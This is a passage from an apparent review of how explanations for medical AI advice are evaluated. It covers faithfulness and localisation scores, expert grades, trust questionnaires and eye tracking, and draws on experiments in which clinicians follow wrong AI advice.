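### Forced attention and thinking aloud

Buçinca and colleagues think the reversal arose because only the proxy task forced people to study the explanations. Participants in the proxy task had rated the ingredient lists as slightly more mentally demanding than the examples (2.94 against 2.79 on a five-point scale). Because people often avoid mental effort, the researchers suspect that participants making real decisions followed the recommendation instead of checking the lists. These participants may also have taken the more demanding explanation as a sign of a more competent AI. Clinicians can often choose whether to open an explanation, so they would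 have even more opportunity to skip it.

This account is plausible, but the experiments did not test it directly. The researchers did not measure how long people studied the explanations, and they asked about mental demand only in the proxy task. The tasks also differed in other ways, including which answer people knew. In the proxy task they knew the right answer but not the AI's, and in the real task the reverse was true. That difference alone could change what people look for in an explanation.

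A small follow-up study offers some support. Eleven people, mostly graduate students, made the real decisions in person while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the examples, nine said they trusted them more, and ten found them easier to understand. These opinions resemble those from the proxy task, even though these participants did the real one. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that having to talk about each decision made people study explanations they might otherwise have skipped.

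If so, asking people to think aloud changes the behaviour that researchers want to observe. For example, the intensive-care clinicians who thought aloud while using a sepsis tool may have considered its advice more carefully than they would on a normal shift.

But part of the follow-up study fits the attention account poorly. Many participants said errors were easier to spot with the examples, yet they agreed with wrong advice more often when it came with examples, the opposite of the online result. More attention seems to have changed their opinions without making them better at rejecting errors. With only 11 participants, however, neither pattern is reliable.

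### When the same people predict and decide

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, gave the same people both tasks. They recruited 1,250 American lay people to estimate the prices of New York flats, most of whom had help from a statistical model. For each flat, these participants guessed the model's estimate, saw it, and then gave their own. The model's estimates were the same for everyone, but participants saw a model that used either two features of the flat or eight, with its formula either visible or hidden.

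People who saw the two-feature formula were best at forward simulation, the task of guessing the model's estimates. But they followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model with its formula hidden, although following it more closely would have made their estimates more accurate. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and lower prices, produced the same result.

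The researchers also included an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The New York formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and did not account for the flat having only one bedroom, so its estimate was far too high. In both experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who could not.

Every participant who was given a model had to think about it before making each estimate, so inattention cannot easily explain these results. People may be able to reproduce a calculation without noticing what it leaves out. For example, someone who correctly adds $350,000 for each of three bathrooms will arrive at the same inflated price as the model.

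Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the details of the formula distracted people from the flat itself, and two further experiments fit this idea. In one, participants estimated all the prices before they learned about the model. Those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than participants in the earlier experiments had. In the other, some participants saw a note pointing out the unusual combination of rooms, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. Forcing people to attend to an explanation may help little if it distracts them from the case. A radiologist interpreting a heat map, for example, could overlook something elsewhere on the X-ray.

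### How far the results apply to clinicians

All of these experiments used lay people with little at stake. In the food experiment, people without AI were right less than half the time, so they had little knowledge to help them challenge bad advice. A radiologist can often reject a wrong suggestion by looking at the X-ray, whatever explanation comes with it. Each participant also saw only three wrong recommendations with each design, and the researchers invented the errors. Raees and Papangelis found that about a third of the reliance experiments they reviewed also used simulated AI.

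A comparison of two explanation designs in one subject may not hold in another. The figures from the food experiment imply that people's answers matched about 68% of all recommendations with examples and 74% with ingredient lists. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found more agreement with the AI's diagnostic advice with examples (76%) than with feature importance (63%). These figures measure only agreement, but they suggest that the effect of examples depends on the task and on what they are compared with.

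There is little evidence from health care about how understanding an AI relates to relying on it. *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) compared rules and examples as ways to explain an AI's advice to people on managing their own diabetes. The rules slightly improved people's understanding of the system. But both kinds of explanation seemed to persuade people to follow advice even when it was wrong, and neither led to better decisions than no explanation.

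No published study appears to have given the same clinicians both a simulation task and a diagnostic task. The closest is *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust* (Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues, 2024), which tested 20 Dutch radiologists and trainees on a program that finds possible lung cancers in CT scans. Participants answered 11 questions about what the program could and could not do in general, and a tutorial raised their average score from 5.7 to 8.6. This was not a simulation task, because the questions did not require them to predict the program's output for a particular scan.

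The radiologists then read seven scans, first alone and then with the program's advice. They changed their recommendation for follow-up care in 12 of 140 readings, and the number of correct recommendations rose from 94 to 100. The published results do not relate quiz scores to these changes, so it is unknown whether the radiologists who understood the program best also used its advice best.

Half of the radiologists also saw an explanation that listed each nodule's size, solidity, margins and location. Some noticed that nodules with similar characteristics received different cancer probabilities, so they could not predict the program's output from the explanation. Trust fell in this group, but they did not change their assessments significantly more or less often than the radiologists without explanations. With ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

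## Computed scores and expert grades of explanations

Computing a score for explanations, or asking a few experts to grade a batch in advance, takes less effort than running proxy tasks. Both methods give an explanation the same value whoever looks at it, so they cannot identify which clinicians will rely on advice too heavily. At best they could show which explanation design works better, or in which cases an explanation is likely to help.

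### Faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model used to reach its answer. A heat map that colours the left lung is unfaithful if the model instead used a label in the corner of the X-ray. Researchers usually test faithfulness by removing whatever the explanation marks as important and checking whether the model's answers get worse.

Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, did this with an AI that grades brain tumours from MRI scans. They removed parts of each scan, starting with those the heat map ranked highest, and tracked how fast the AI's accuracy fell. They then repeated the test, removing parts in random order. If accuracy averaged 80% with random removal and 50% when they followed the heat map, the map would score 0.3. The scale runs from −1 to 1, and a map that ranks regions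 no better than chance scores 0.

In another test, the researcher covers one small square of the image at a time, records how much the model's output changes, and checks whether the squares that change it most are also the most strongly coloured on the heat map. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) cites correlations of only 0.21 and 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement, for a standard type of heat map on two widely used image models.

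*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) compared heat map methods on breast MRI scans and found that their ranking depended strongly on the test protocol. The method a developer picks as "most faithful" may therefore be the one that suits a particular test.

A good faithfulness score is evidence that the map describes the model, but not that the model is right or that a doctor could tell from the map when the model is wrong.

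### Localisation

Localisation is the overlap between a heat map and the abnormality a radiologist has marked. The simplest version, the pointing game, counts a hit if the map's strongest point falls inside the marked region. Intersection over union divides the area shared by the heat map and the marked region by the total area they cover together.

Suppose a radiologist outlines a cloudy patch of 40 square centimetres. The heat map colours 60 square centimetres, of which 30 lie inside the outline. Together the two regions cover 40 + 60 − 30 = 70 square centimetres, so the score is 30/70, or 0.43. Because heat maps fade gradually, the researcher has to decide how strong a colour must be to count. A stricter cut-off might leave 25 square centimetres, all inside the outline, and the score would then be 25/40, or 0.63. With a common pass mark of 0.5, the same heat map would fail at the first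 cut-off and pass at the second.

Heat maps often do poorly on these tests. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) compared two chest X-ray models with radiologists on 520 marked findings. The better model's heat maps scored a hit 57.5% of the time, versus 88.8% for radiologists who marked the most representative point. That model's hit rate ranged from 96% for enlarged hearts at one hospital to 5% for thickening of the lung's lining at another.

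A low localisation score can mean that the map describes the model badly, or that the map is accurate but the model relies on the wrong part of the image. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) makes this distinction using a brain tumour dataset in which earlier researchers had predicted the type of tumour from parts of the image outside the tumour. A faithful map of a model that did this would highlight those parts and score poorly for localisation. A map can also highlight the tumour even though the model relied on something else. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* therefore recommends one kind of map to readers who want to know why a model reported a finding, and another to those who want to know where the finding is.

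### Expert grades

Experts can grade an explanation's correctness (whether what it states or highlights is medically accurate) and its informativeness (whether it gives enough relevant detail to help with the decision). In *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), three radiologists graded the correctness of heat maps and written explanations for chest X-rays on a seven-point scale.

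An explanation can earn a high grade even when the diagnosis is wrong, because the radiologists then judged how correctly it pointed out features that would be relevant to that diagnosis. For example, an explanation might accurately describe a cloudy patch and cite it as evidence of pneumonia when the patch has another cause. Kayser and colleagues distinguish correctness from faithfulness and from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation.

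Other researchers have asked experts to grade how informative explanations are, along with related qualities. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), a study of a muscle disease, seven radiologists assessed five heat maps, and none agreed that the maps were specific. In *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging*, 26 medical experts judged two kinds of heat map to be reasonably relevant and understandable, but were neutral on whether the maps had improved their trust in AI. Such grades can show that an explanation is vague or medically wrong, but not whether anyone who saw it accepted or rejected the AI's diagnosis.

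### Scores for right and wrong answers

Any of these scores can help with reliance only if explanations of right answers score differently from explanations of wrong ones. Chapagai and colleagues tested this with a score for how strongly each heat map concentrated on the chest rather than the rest of the image. They scored findings that the models had reported at the hospital that supplied the training data, a second American hospital and two hospitals in Vietnam.

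At the training hospital, the heat map score was nearly useless for spotting errors. In randomly chosen pairs of one correct and one wrong finding, the correct one had the higher score 48% of the time for one model and 52% for the other. The models' own confidence did better, at 65% and 66%. In Vietnam the heat map score's figure rose to 62% for one model, largely because the mix of findings was different. Combining the score with the model's confidence, using a rule fitted at the training hospital, detected errors in Vietnam less well than confidence alone.

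Chapagai and colleagues point out that strong evidence for a finding produces a confident false alarm, and that this evidence lies in the chest, as it does for a correct finding. Their score was coarse, since a map highlighting the wrong lung could score as well as one highlighting the correct lung. But it would detect a model that ignores the chest, which is the kind of error heat maps should make most obvious, and most wrong findings did not show that error. The researchers did not show the maps to clinicians.

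Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, compared localisation scores directly with people's decisions. They asked 320 lay people whether an AI had labelled photographs of everyday objects or dogs correctly. The correlation between a heat map's localisation score and how often people judged that image correctly ranged from −0.12 to 0.22. The researchers calculated it only for photographs that the AI had labelled correctly, so it shows that localisation barely predicted whether people accepted correct labels, but it does not measure over-reliance.

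Some participants saw maps from a separate program that highlights the most prominent object without using any information from the AI, so the maps could be faithful only by accident. On everyday objects, people who used these maps judged 72.1% of labels correctly, compared with 72.6% and 73.9% for two real explanation methods. These differences could easily be due to chance. However, two thirds of the labels were wrong, and people with the unrelated maps tended to reject more labels, which would have raised their score.

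### Heat maps that exposed a biased model

The University of Michigan experiment with 457 clinicians tested what happens when a heat map does reveal an error. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published it in JAMA in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, a news magazine for hospital doctors, the clinicians first diagnosed two cases without AI and then six with AI advice, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps.

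One biased model rated heart failure as likely in overweight patients, and its heat map highlighted body fat, one of the researchers told Axios (*AI guardrails can fall short in health care*, 2023). Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the flaw to be obvious and expected clinicians to notice it.

| | Without heat map | With heat map |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
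| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by about 11 percentage points, mainly by leading them to diagnose conditions that patients did not have. Heat maps recovered about 2 of those points. The 95% confidence interval for this effect ran from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the experiment does not prove that the maps were useless. But even a gain of 7.2 points would have left clinicians about 4 points less accurate than they were without AI.

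A developer who checked these maps for localisation could have discovered the bias before any clinician used the model. The clinicians had the same information but mostly did not act on it. In the University of Michigan's account, Jabbour explains this by saying that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it means. Someone might see colour on the collarbones without realising that the model had made little use of the lungs. The participants were also hospital generalists answering a web survey, and specialists might have understood the maps better.

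### A heat map chosen for faithfulness

In Jin and colleagues' experiment, 35 Canadian neurosurgeons, most of them still in training, each read up to 25 brain scans and decided whether the tumour was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive kind of glioma, or a lower-grade glioma. For each scan, they gave an initial answer, which they could change after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing a heat map. The AI was right on 22 of the 25 scans.

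The researchers had used their removal test to measure the faithfulness of 16 heat map methods and had chosen SmoothGrad, which had the highest score, 0.33.

| | Alone | With AI answer | With heat map added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 576 of 670 | 612 of 670 | 616 of 670 |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 50 of 89 | 42 of 89 | 43 of 89 |

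The AI's answer led to 36 corrections and 8 new errors, a significant improvement in average accuracy. Adding the heat map then changed only 13 of 759 decisions, 9 of them for the better, and did not significantly improve average accuracy.

The evidence about wrong advice comes from only three scans. On one, no doctor gave the recorded answer at any stage, and the researchers question whether that answer is right. On the other two, the doctors were right in 50 of 60 decisions when working alone, 42 after seeing the AI's answer and 43 after seeing the heat map. They rated these two maps below average for how closely the highlighted areas matched their own judgement (4.1 and 5.1 out of 10, against 6.1 overall). But on the scan with the lower-rated map, one fewer doctor was right after seeing the map than before.

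Interviews with five of the neurosurgeons suggest why the maps made so little difference. The doctors could see where the AI had found something important but not what it had found there. One could not work out why the map highlighted one area but not a larger area of dead tissue elsewhere in the tumour. The maps were more useful for searching the scan, because they drew attention to small second tumours that a doctor could miss. Another neurosurgeon refused to trust predictions whose maps highlighted areas outside the tumour, even if the predictions were right.

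*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, counts this among only eight studies (15.7% of those it assessed) with a low risk of bias. Still, doctors had already committed to an answer twice before they saw the map, which may have hidden some of its effect. They also saw only one kind of map, so the experiment cannot show whether a less faithful one would have been less useful. It does show that choosing the most faithful of 16 methods was not enough to produce a clear benefit.

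### Explanations graded for correctness

Kayser and colleagues found that the quality of explanations did matter, although they measured a different kind of quality. Their 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays with AI advice that was right 70% of the time. The advice came alone for 20 X-rays, with a heat map for 20, with a written explanation for 20, and with both for 20.

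Averaged over all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. The researchers then used the radiologists' grades to divide the explanations into a more correct half and a less correct half. More correct explanations made people more accurate when the AI's advice was right but less accurate when it was wrong. For example, the AI wrongly reported bleeding in the lungs on one X-ray, and highly graded explanations misled people into agreeing. On another, it wrongly reported a collapsed area of lung, and poorly graded explanations helped people notice the mistake.

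Explanations helped when their correctness matched that of the advice. In those cases, people who saw both a heat map and a written explanation were 6.3 points more accurate than people who saw neither. When the correctness of the explanation and the advice did not match, accuracy with heat maps fell by 4.9 points.

Written explanations alone did the most harm when the advice was wrong. People who saw them were then 6.2 points less accurate than people who saw heat maps and 7.3 points less accurate than people who saw both. If the written explanation was also among the more correct ones, people were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the wrong advice than if they had seen no explanation.

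An average grade is therefore a poor guide to reliance. Suppose one design gets a grade of 6 whether the advice is right or wrong, while another gets 5 for right advice and 2 for wrong advice. If the advice is right 70% of the time, the second design averages only 4.1, but it is the only one that gives doctors a way to tell good advice from bad. A developer could calculate the gap between grades for right and wrong advice by grading explanations for cases with known diagnoses.

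The experiment is a limited test of that idea. Kayser and colleagues used a real model's explanations and did not assign correctness at random, so cases with matching explanations may have differed in other ways. They also chose X-rays to give an even spread of grades, so mismatches could be more or less common in practice. Some results were no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the benefit of combined explanations in matching cases remained significant.

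### Why the results differ

The results of the three experiments differ less than their conclusions suggest. Kayser and colleagues' published differences imply that in matching cases, heat maps alone raised accuracy by only about 2 points over no explanation. Jabbour and colleagues found gains of about 1.5 points with the standard model and 2 with the biased ones, and Jin and colleagues found a gain of 0.8. The large benefit came from combining heat maps with text. The neurosurgeons had asked for something close to this when they complained that the maps did not describe what they highlighted.

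The choice of measure also matters. Jin and colleagues selected for faithfulness, which does not require the map to look different when the AI is wrong. An AI can use the right part of a tumour and still get its grade wrong, and a perfectly faithful map would then look reasonable. Kayser and colleagues asked whether the explanation was correct when the advice was correct and poor when it was not, which is much closer to what a doctor needs to know when deciding whether to rely on the advice.

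Clinicians may follow wrong advice even when the explanation also looks wrong. The heat maps of Jabbour and colleagues' biased models looked wrong when the advice was wrong, yet clinicians still followed much of that advice. Attention may explain part of the difference between this result and that of Kayser and colleagues, who asked participants how useful each explanation had been, partly to make them engage with it. They also doubled the pay of the top fifth of performers and screened applicants with a short X-ray quiz. These conditions make an effect of explanation correctness unusually likely to appear, and experiments in radiology and dermatology in 2026 found only a limited effect.

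None of the three teams showed clinicians several heat map methods with different faithfulness or localisation scores, so these experiments did not test whether the scores can predict which method leads clinicians to rely on AI more appropriately.

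## Questionnaires and whether the answers match behaviour

A questionnaire records each clinician's own opinion, unlike a computed score or an expert grade, so it might show which clinicians are likely to follow bad advice. Researchers can also easily add a few questions to the end of almost any experiment.

### What people rate

Most questionnaires contain statements that people rate from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", usually on a five-point scale. The statements may be about an explanation, a program as a whole or a single piece of advice.

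The Explanation Satisfaction Scale, from Hoffman and colleagues' *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), has eight statements about an explanation. The System Causability Scale, from *Measuring the Quality of Explanations* (2019), has ten, mostly about whether people could follow an explanation and connect it with what they already knew. *Features of Explainability* (2022) reprints eight statements by Hoffman and colleagues about trust in a program. In *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026) developed ten statements about one piece of health advice, five on trust and five on distrust. Other researchers write a question or two of their own.

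| Questionnaire | What people rate | Sample statement |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation Satisfaction Scale | The explanation | "The explanation of how the app works has sufficient detail" |
| System Causability Scale | The explanation | "I understood the explanations within the context of my work" |
| Trust scale of Hoffman and colleagues | The program | "I am wary of the app" |
| TAIGHA | One piece of advice | "I feel positive about relying on the AI's advice" |
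| Single statement used by Nicolson and colleagues | The explanation | "I found the explanations helpful in making my estimates" |

The statement on the satisfaction scale most closely related to appropriate reliance is that the explanation "lets me judge when I should trust and not trust" the program. People's ratings of it measure whether they believe they can tell good advice from bad, rather than their ability to do so. A doctor who has just accepted a wrong diagnosis because of a convincing explanation could agree as strongly as one who has caught the error.

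General-purpose statements can also fit a task poorly. One statement on the System Causability Scale, about needing more references, gives medical guidelines as an example, and *APOLLO* (2024) kept that wording when testing warnings about phishing emails. *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users* (2025) dropped one of the scale's ten statements and reworded three for an Italian version, after asking experts to review it. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) traces the scale to a "quick and dirty" usability questionnaire for industrial systems, and criticises its designers for putting brevity ahead of validity.

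Kopka and colleagues criticise trust scales for a different reason, arguing that most measure trustworthiness, meaning the qualities people see in a system, instead of trust itself. For example, Hoffman and colleagues ask people whether they agree that the program works very quickly. A doctor could agree and still not want to follow its diagnosis.

### Scoring and internal consistency

Researchers usually score a questionnaire by turning each answer into a number from 1 to 5, reversing the scores for negative statements, and averaging the results. Strong agreement with "I am wary of the app" therefore counts as 1 instead of 5. Scores on the System Causability Scale run from 0 to 1, and *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) treats 0.68 as average. Averaging assumes that the steps between answers are equal. *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*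 acknowledges that the step from "strongly disagree" to "disagree" may differ in size from the others, which would make an average misleading.

Researchers then check internal consistency, the extent to which people's answers to the different statements rise and fall together. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. If a questionnaire has k statements and the answers to any two of them correlate at r on average, then, in its standardised form:

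alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The five trust statements in TAIGHA have an average correlation of 0.75, which gives a Cronbach's alpha of 0.94. Researchers commonly accept values above about 0.7. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), which used an older trust scale, reported 0.73 for trust and 0.68 for distrust.

A high alpha is easy to get by asking nearly the same question several times. TAIGHA includes statements about feeling "comfortable" following the advice and feeling "positive" about relying on it, and few people would answer those very differently. Kopka and colleagues accept that their scale is narrow. More importantly, the formula for alpha uses only the questionnaire answers, so a scale can have an alpha of 0.94 and still be unrelated to anything people do.

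Alpha also does not show whether two clinicians would give the same explanation the same rating. Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, asked ten Italian clinicians to rate explanations of an AI's predictions about which COVID-19 patients needed hospital care. Two clinicians independently rated each case on whether the explanation was easy to understand and whether it helped them decide. No pair reached even moderate agreement for any of the three kinds of explanation. This disagreement makes it hard to grade the explanation itself. It matters less for predicting individual behaviour, because an explanation may really help one clinician and not another, but only their decisions can show whether it did.

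### When questionnaires agree with each other

Researchers sometimes support a questionnaire by showing that its scores correlate with those of another. In *How Can Explainable AI Improve Trust and Transparency in Medical Diagnosis Systems*, Seitenov, Bekbussinova and colleagues (2026) surveyed 30 students of medicine, dentistry and pharmacy. Students with more confidence in AI-assisted diagnoses also rated explainable AI as more useful, with a correlation of 0.60, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The researchers took this as support for the idea that explanations lead people to adopt AI. But the students made no diagnoses in the survey, so the results could not show whether either answer predicts reliance.

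The students answered both sets of questions in one sitting and on the same five-point scale. A student who is enthusiastic about technology, or who tends to agree with questionnaire statements, will score high on both. That could produce a correlation even if neither set of answers predicted how the student would treat a suggested diagnosis.

The correlation also places almost no limit on how either answer relates to behaviour. Suppose another experiment established that confidence correlates with reliance at 0.5. Given the correlation of 0.60 between confidence and usefulness, the correlation between usefulness and reliance could lie anywhere in the range

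0.6 × 0.5 ± √((1 − 0.6²) × (1 − 0.5²)) = 0.30 ± 0.69

That range runs from −0.39 to 0.99. Students who found explanations more useful might rely on AI much more, or somewhat less.

Bergomi and colleagues' experiment shows how little ratings can reveal about the quality of decisions. Their two ratings correlated with each other, at more than 0.45 overall. The clinicians also agreed with 86% of the AI's predictions, although the researchers had chosen the cases so that half of the predictions differed from what had actually happened to the patient. Even if the clinicians accepted all 50 correct predictions, they must have accepted at least 36 of the 50 incorrect ones, or 72%. (Some of those may have been defensible, since doctors deciding whom to admit during a pandemic also made mistakes.)

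In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians judged a language model's visible reasoning and ranked competing outputs by how far they would rely on each. They ranked the model's output first in 153 of the 265 cases where they preferred its reasoning, but in only 1 of the 50 where they rejected it. The physicians' opinions were consistent, but the ranking, which the paper calls "behavioral reliance", is still a questionnaire answer about what they intended to do and doesn't measure their decisions about patients.

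### Clinicians' trust and their decisions

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, compared ratings with decisions. They asked 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine to diagnose eight chest X-rays. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis and a simple written explanation listing the findings that supported it. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some participants it came from an AI and others it came from an experienced radiologist. The advice was wrong for two of the X-rays.

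For each X-ray, participants answered four questions on a seven-point scale: whether they agreed with the findings, how useful the findings were, how much they trusted the source and whether they would consult it again. The answers were highly consistent, with an alpha of at least 0.89. Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower when it was labelled as coming from an AI, but the label made no significant difference to their diagnoses, whether the advice was right or wrong.

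Gaube and colleagues suggest that the difference in ratings may have been too small to affect decisions, or that the radiologists may have given the answers they thought were expected. The experiment could also have missed a modest effect on decisions. It does show that a group of experts can express a clear preference for human advice without noticeably acting on it.

The ratings partly distinguished wrong advice from right. Radiologists rated wrong advice a point lower than right advice, and the other doctors rated it 0.4 points lower. Even so, 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other doctors gave the wrong diagnosis both times they received wrong advice. Gaube and colleagues tested whether the doctors' characteristics, including their attitude to AI, their self-reported knowledge of it and their years of practice, predicted who would be misled both times. None did so significantly.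 However, each doctor received only two pieces of wrong advice, so the experiment measured individual susceptibility very crudely.

In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave participants many more errors to judge, with wrong AI advice in 11 of 21 short cases. The 59 nurses and 9 physicians each read all 21 cases with the AI's diagnosis and recommendation. They accepted or rejected the advice and rated how much they trusted it, how transparent it was and how likely they were to act on it.

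On average, participants trusted wrong advice about 0.8 points less than right advice on a seven-point scale, after adjustment for other factors. They still accepted half of the wrong advice. Choudhury and colleagues conclude that lower trust in bad advice does not mean that clinicians will reject it.

That conclusion is sound, but trust and behaviour may still have been related. Participants accepted about 84% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice, and they also reported less trust in the wrong advice. The researchers did not test whether participants who reported less trust in a particular recommendation were more likely to reject it. If they had, some of the relationship would have come from the questionnaire itself, because one of the three trust questions asked how likely participants were to act on the advice.

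The participants had also rated their general trust in AI before they saw any cases. After accounting for other characteristics, the researchers found no clear relationship between this rating and the participants' trust in individual recommendations. A hospital that surveyed its staff about AI in general might therefore learn little about how they would respond to a particular recommendation.

### Trust and reliance among lay people

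Two experiments with lay people did measure the correlation between individuals' trust and their behaviour. Kopka and colleagues gave 385 British adults a description of someone's symptoms and asked them whether to seek emergency care, see a doctor within days or wait. Participants then read advice from a language model, chose again and completed the TAIGHA scale. The analysis of reliance covered the 146 people whose first choice differed from the advice, since only they could switch to it.

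People who reported more trust were more likely to switch, with a correlation of 0.35. The correlation was 0.24 for the most commonly used older scale, which covers automated systems in general, and 0.07 for a scale of people's general tendency to trust technology. This suggests that questions about a specific piece of advice predict behaviour better than broad ones, although the difference between 0.35 and 0.24 is small enough that it could be chance.

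Participants completed the scale after making their final choice. Someone who has just followed the advice may report trusting it to seem consistent, so some of the correlation may reflect the effect of behaviour on reported trust. The analysis also did not separate correct advice from incorrect advice, so it shows how much people relied on the AI but not whether their reliance was appropriate.

The second experiment, in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), studied fact-checking by 208 English-speaking online workers who were not experts in the task. Each saw eight claims, such as that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics, with a language model's verdict on whether each claim was true. They could use the verdict or choose to do more research. The verdict was wrong for half the claims. People who reported more trust in the AI afterwards had used more of its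 verdicts, with a correlation of 0.425.

A correlation of that size is too weak to identify which individuals will rely more on the verdicts. If both measures were normally distributed, about 64% of people with above-average trust would also show above-average reliance, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. Greater reliance was also no advantage when half of the verdicts were wrong. People with higher trust used the source documents behind the verdicts less, although these were their best means of catching an error.

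The figure is uncertain. Warren and colleagues divided participants into three groups that saw different explanations, and they report a negative correlation between trust and use of the verdicts within every group. Pooling the groups could produce a positive correlation only if they differed greatly in both trust and use, but they did not differ significantly in either. At least some of the published figures are therefore probably wrong.

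### Rated usefulness and drug doses

The most direct test of whether clinicians' opinions of an explanation match their behaviour concerned treatment. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues gave 86 intensive-care doctors 16 written sepsis cases each and asked them to choose doses of intravenous fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. The doctors had no help with some cases. For others, they saw the doses colleagues had chosen, an AI's suggested doses, or the AI's doses with a display of feature importance.

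Seeing the AI's suggestion shifted the average fluid dose by 90 millilitres an hour compared with doctors who had no help. When the suggestion came with an explanation, the shift was almost the same, at 85 millilitres an hour. The result for the other drug was similar.

Afterwards, the doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations from 1 to 5. Their ratings did not correlate with how close their doses were to the AI's when they had seen an explanation. Their general attitude to AI was also not significantly related to how closely they followed its suggestions. Nagendran and colleagues concluded that self-reports are of doubtful value for evaluating explanations in clinical experts.

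The result seriously challenges usefulness ratings, but adherence was measured by how close the final dose was to the AI's suggestion, which is a poor measure of the explanation's effect. Suppose the AI suggests 110 millilitres an hour. One doctor would have given 100 anyway, ignores the explanation and prescribes 100. Another would have given 300, finds the explanation persuasive and prescribes 180. The second doctor lowered the dose by 120 millilitres an hour because of the advice and its explanation, but the first counts as more adherent because 100 is closer to 110. The doctors did not record a dose before seeing the advice, so the researchers could not calculate each doctor's weight of advice, which is the fraction of the distance from the initial dose to the AI's suggestion that the doctor moved.

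A doctor might also find an explanation useful because it exposes bad advice. Several participants commented that the factors shown did not seem physiologically plausible. If such an explanation convinced a doctor to ignore the suggested dose, it would have been useful because it reduced adherence. Doctors who found explanations useful for rejecting bad advice could then cancel out those who found them useful for following good advice. The experiment could not separate the two groups because there is no agreed correct dose for these patients.

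The low ratings are another limitation. Trainees gave the explanations an average of 2.22 and senior doctors 1.97, so few participants can have found them very useful. A correlation shrinks when answers cover only part of the possible range. For example, if usefulness and reliance correlated at 0.5 across the full range of opinion, the correlation would be about 0.36 in a sample whose ratings were only two thirds as spread out. Ratings still typically varied by about one point around the average, so the narrow range can explain only part of the missing correlation. The experiment also cannot show how doctors behave when they are enthusiastic about an explanation.

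### Where physicians look

Eye tracking lets researchers observe attention without asking about it. In the later simulation study by Nagendran and colleagues, the 19 physicians wore glasses with three cameras, one facing outwards and one pointing at each eye. The recordings showed each fixation, when a physician's gaze rested on the patient mannequin, the monitor, the paper chart or a particular part of the AI's screen. The glasses also recorded blinking, which usually slows when people concentrate.

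The AI screen displayed four explanations at once, including feature importance and similar cases from the training data. Physicians later rated how useful each one was. For all four, the ratings did not correlate with how often the physicians had looked at that explanation.

A long look does not prove that an explanation helped. Physicians rated the display of similar cases far below the explanations in general (1.4 against 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4), yet they looked at it more, relative to its size on the screen, than at any other explanation. They may have been interested in it or trying to work out what it meant. They also blinked about twice as often when looking at the AI's displays as when looking at the patient, monitor and chart, which may mean they were concentrating less.

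This study compared ratings with attention, not with reliance. As described earlier, how often the physicians looked at the AI screen was not clearly related to how much they changed their doses, so a mismatch between ratings and gaze is weak evidence that ratings fail to predict reliance. The sample was also small, partly because the equipment could not reliably detect some physicians' pupils.

Eye tracking is more useful for finding out how clinicians reach a decision. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* makes this case for chest X-rays. Two radiologists might both accept a suggested diagnosis, one after checking it against the X-ray and the other without looking again. Their recorded decisions would be identical, but only the first radiologist could have caught an error.

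### Sonographers who knew what had helped them

Nicolson and colleagues found a strong relationship between ratings and results. In their ultrasound experiment, nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician worked first without help, then with the program's estimates, and finally with its explanations as well. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 and then to 14.3. The second improvement was not significant, and the effect of explanations varied widely between participants, some of whom did worse with them than without.

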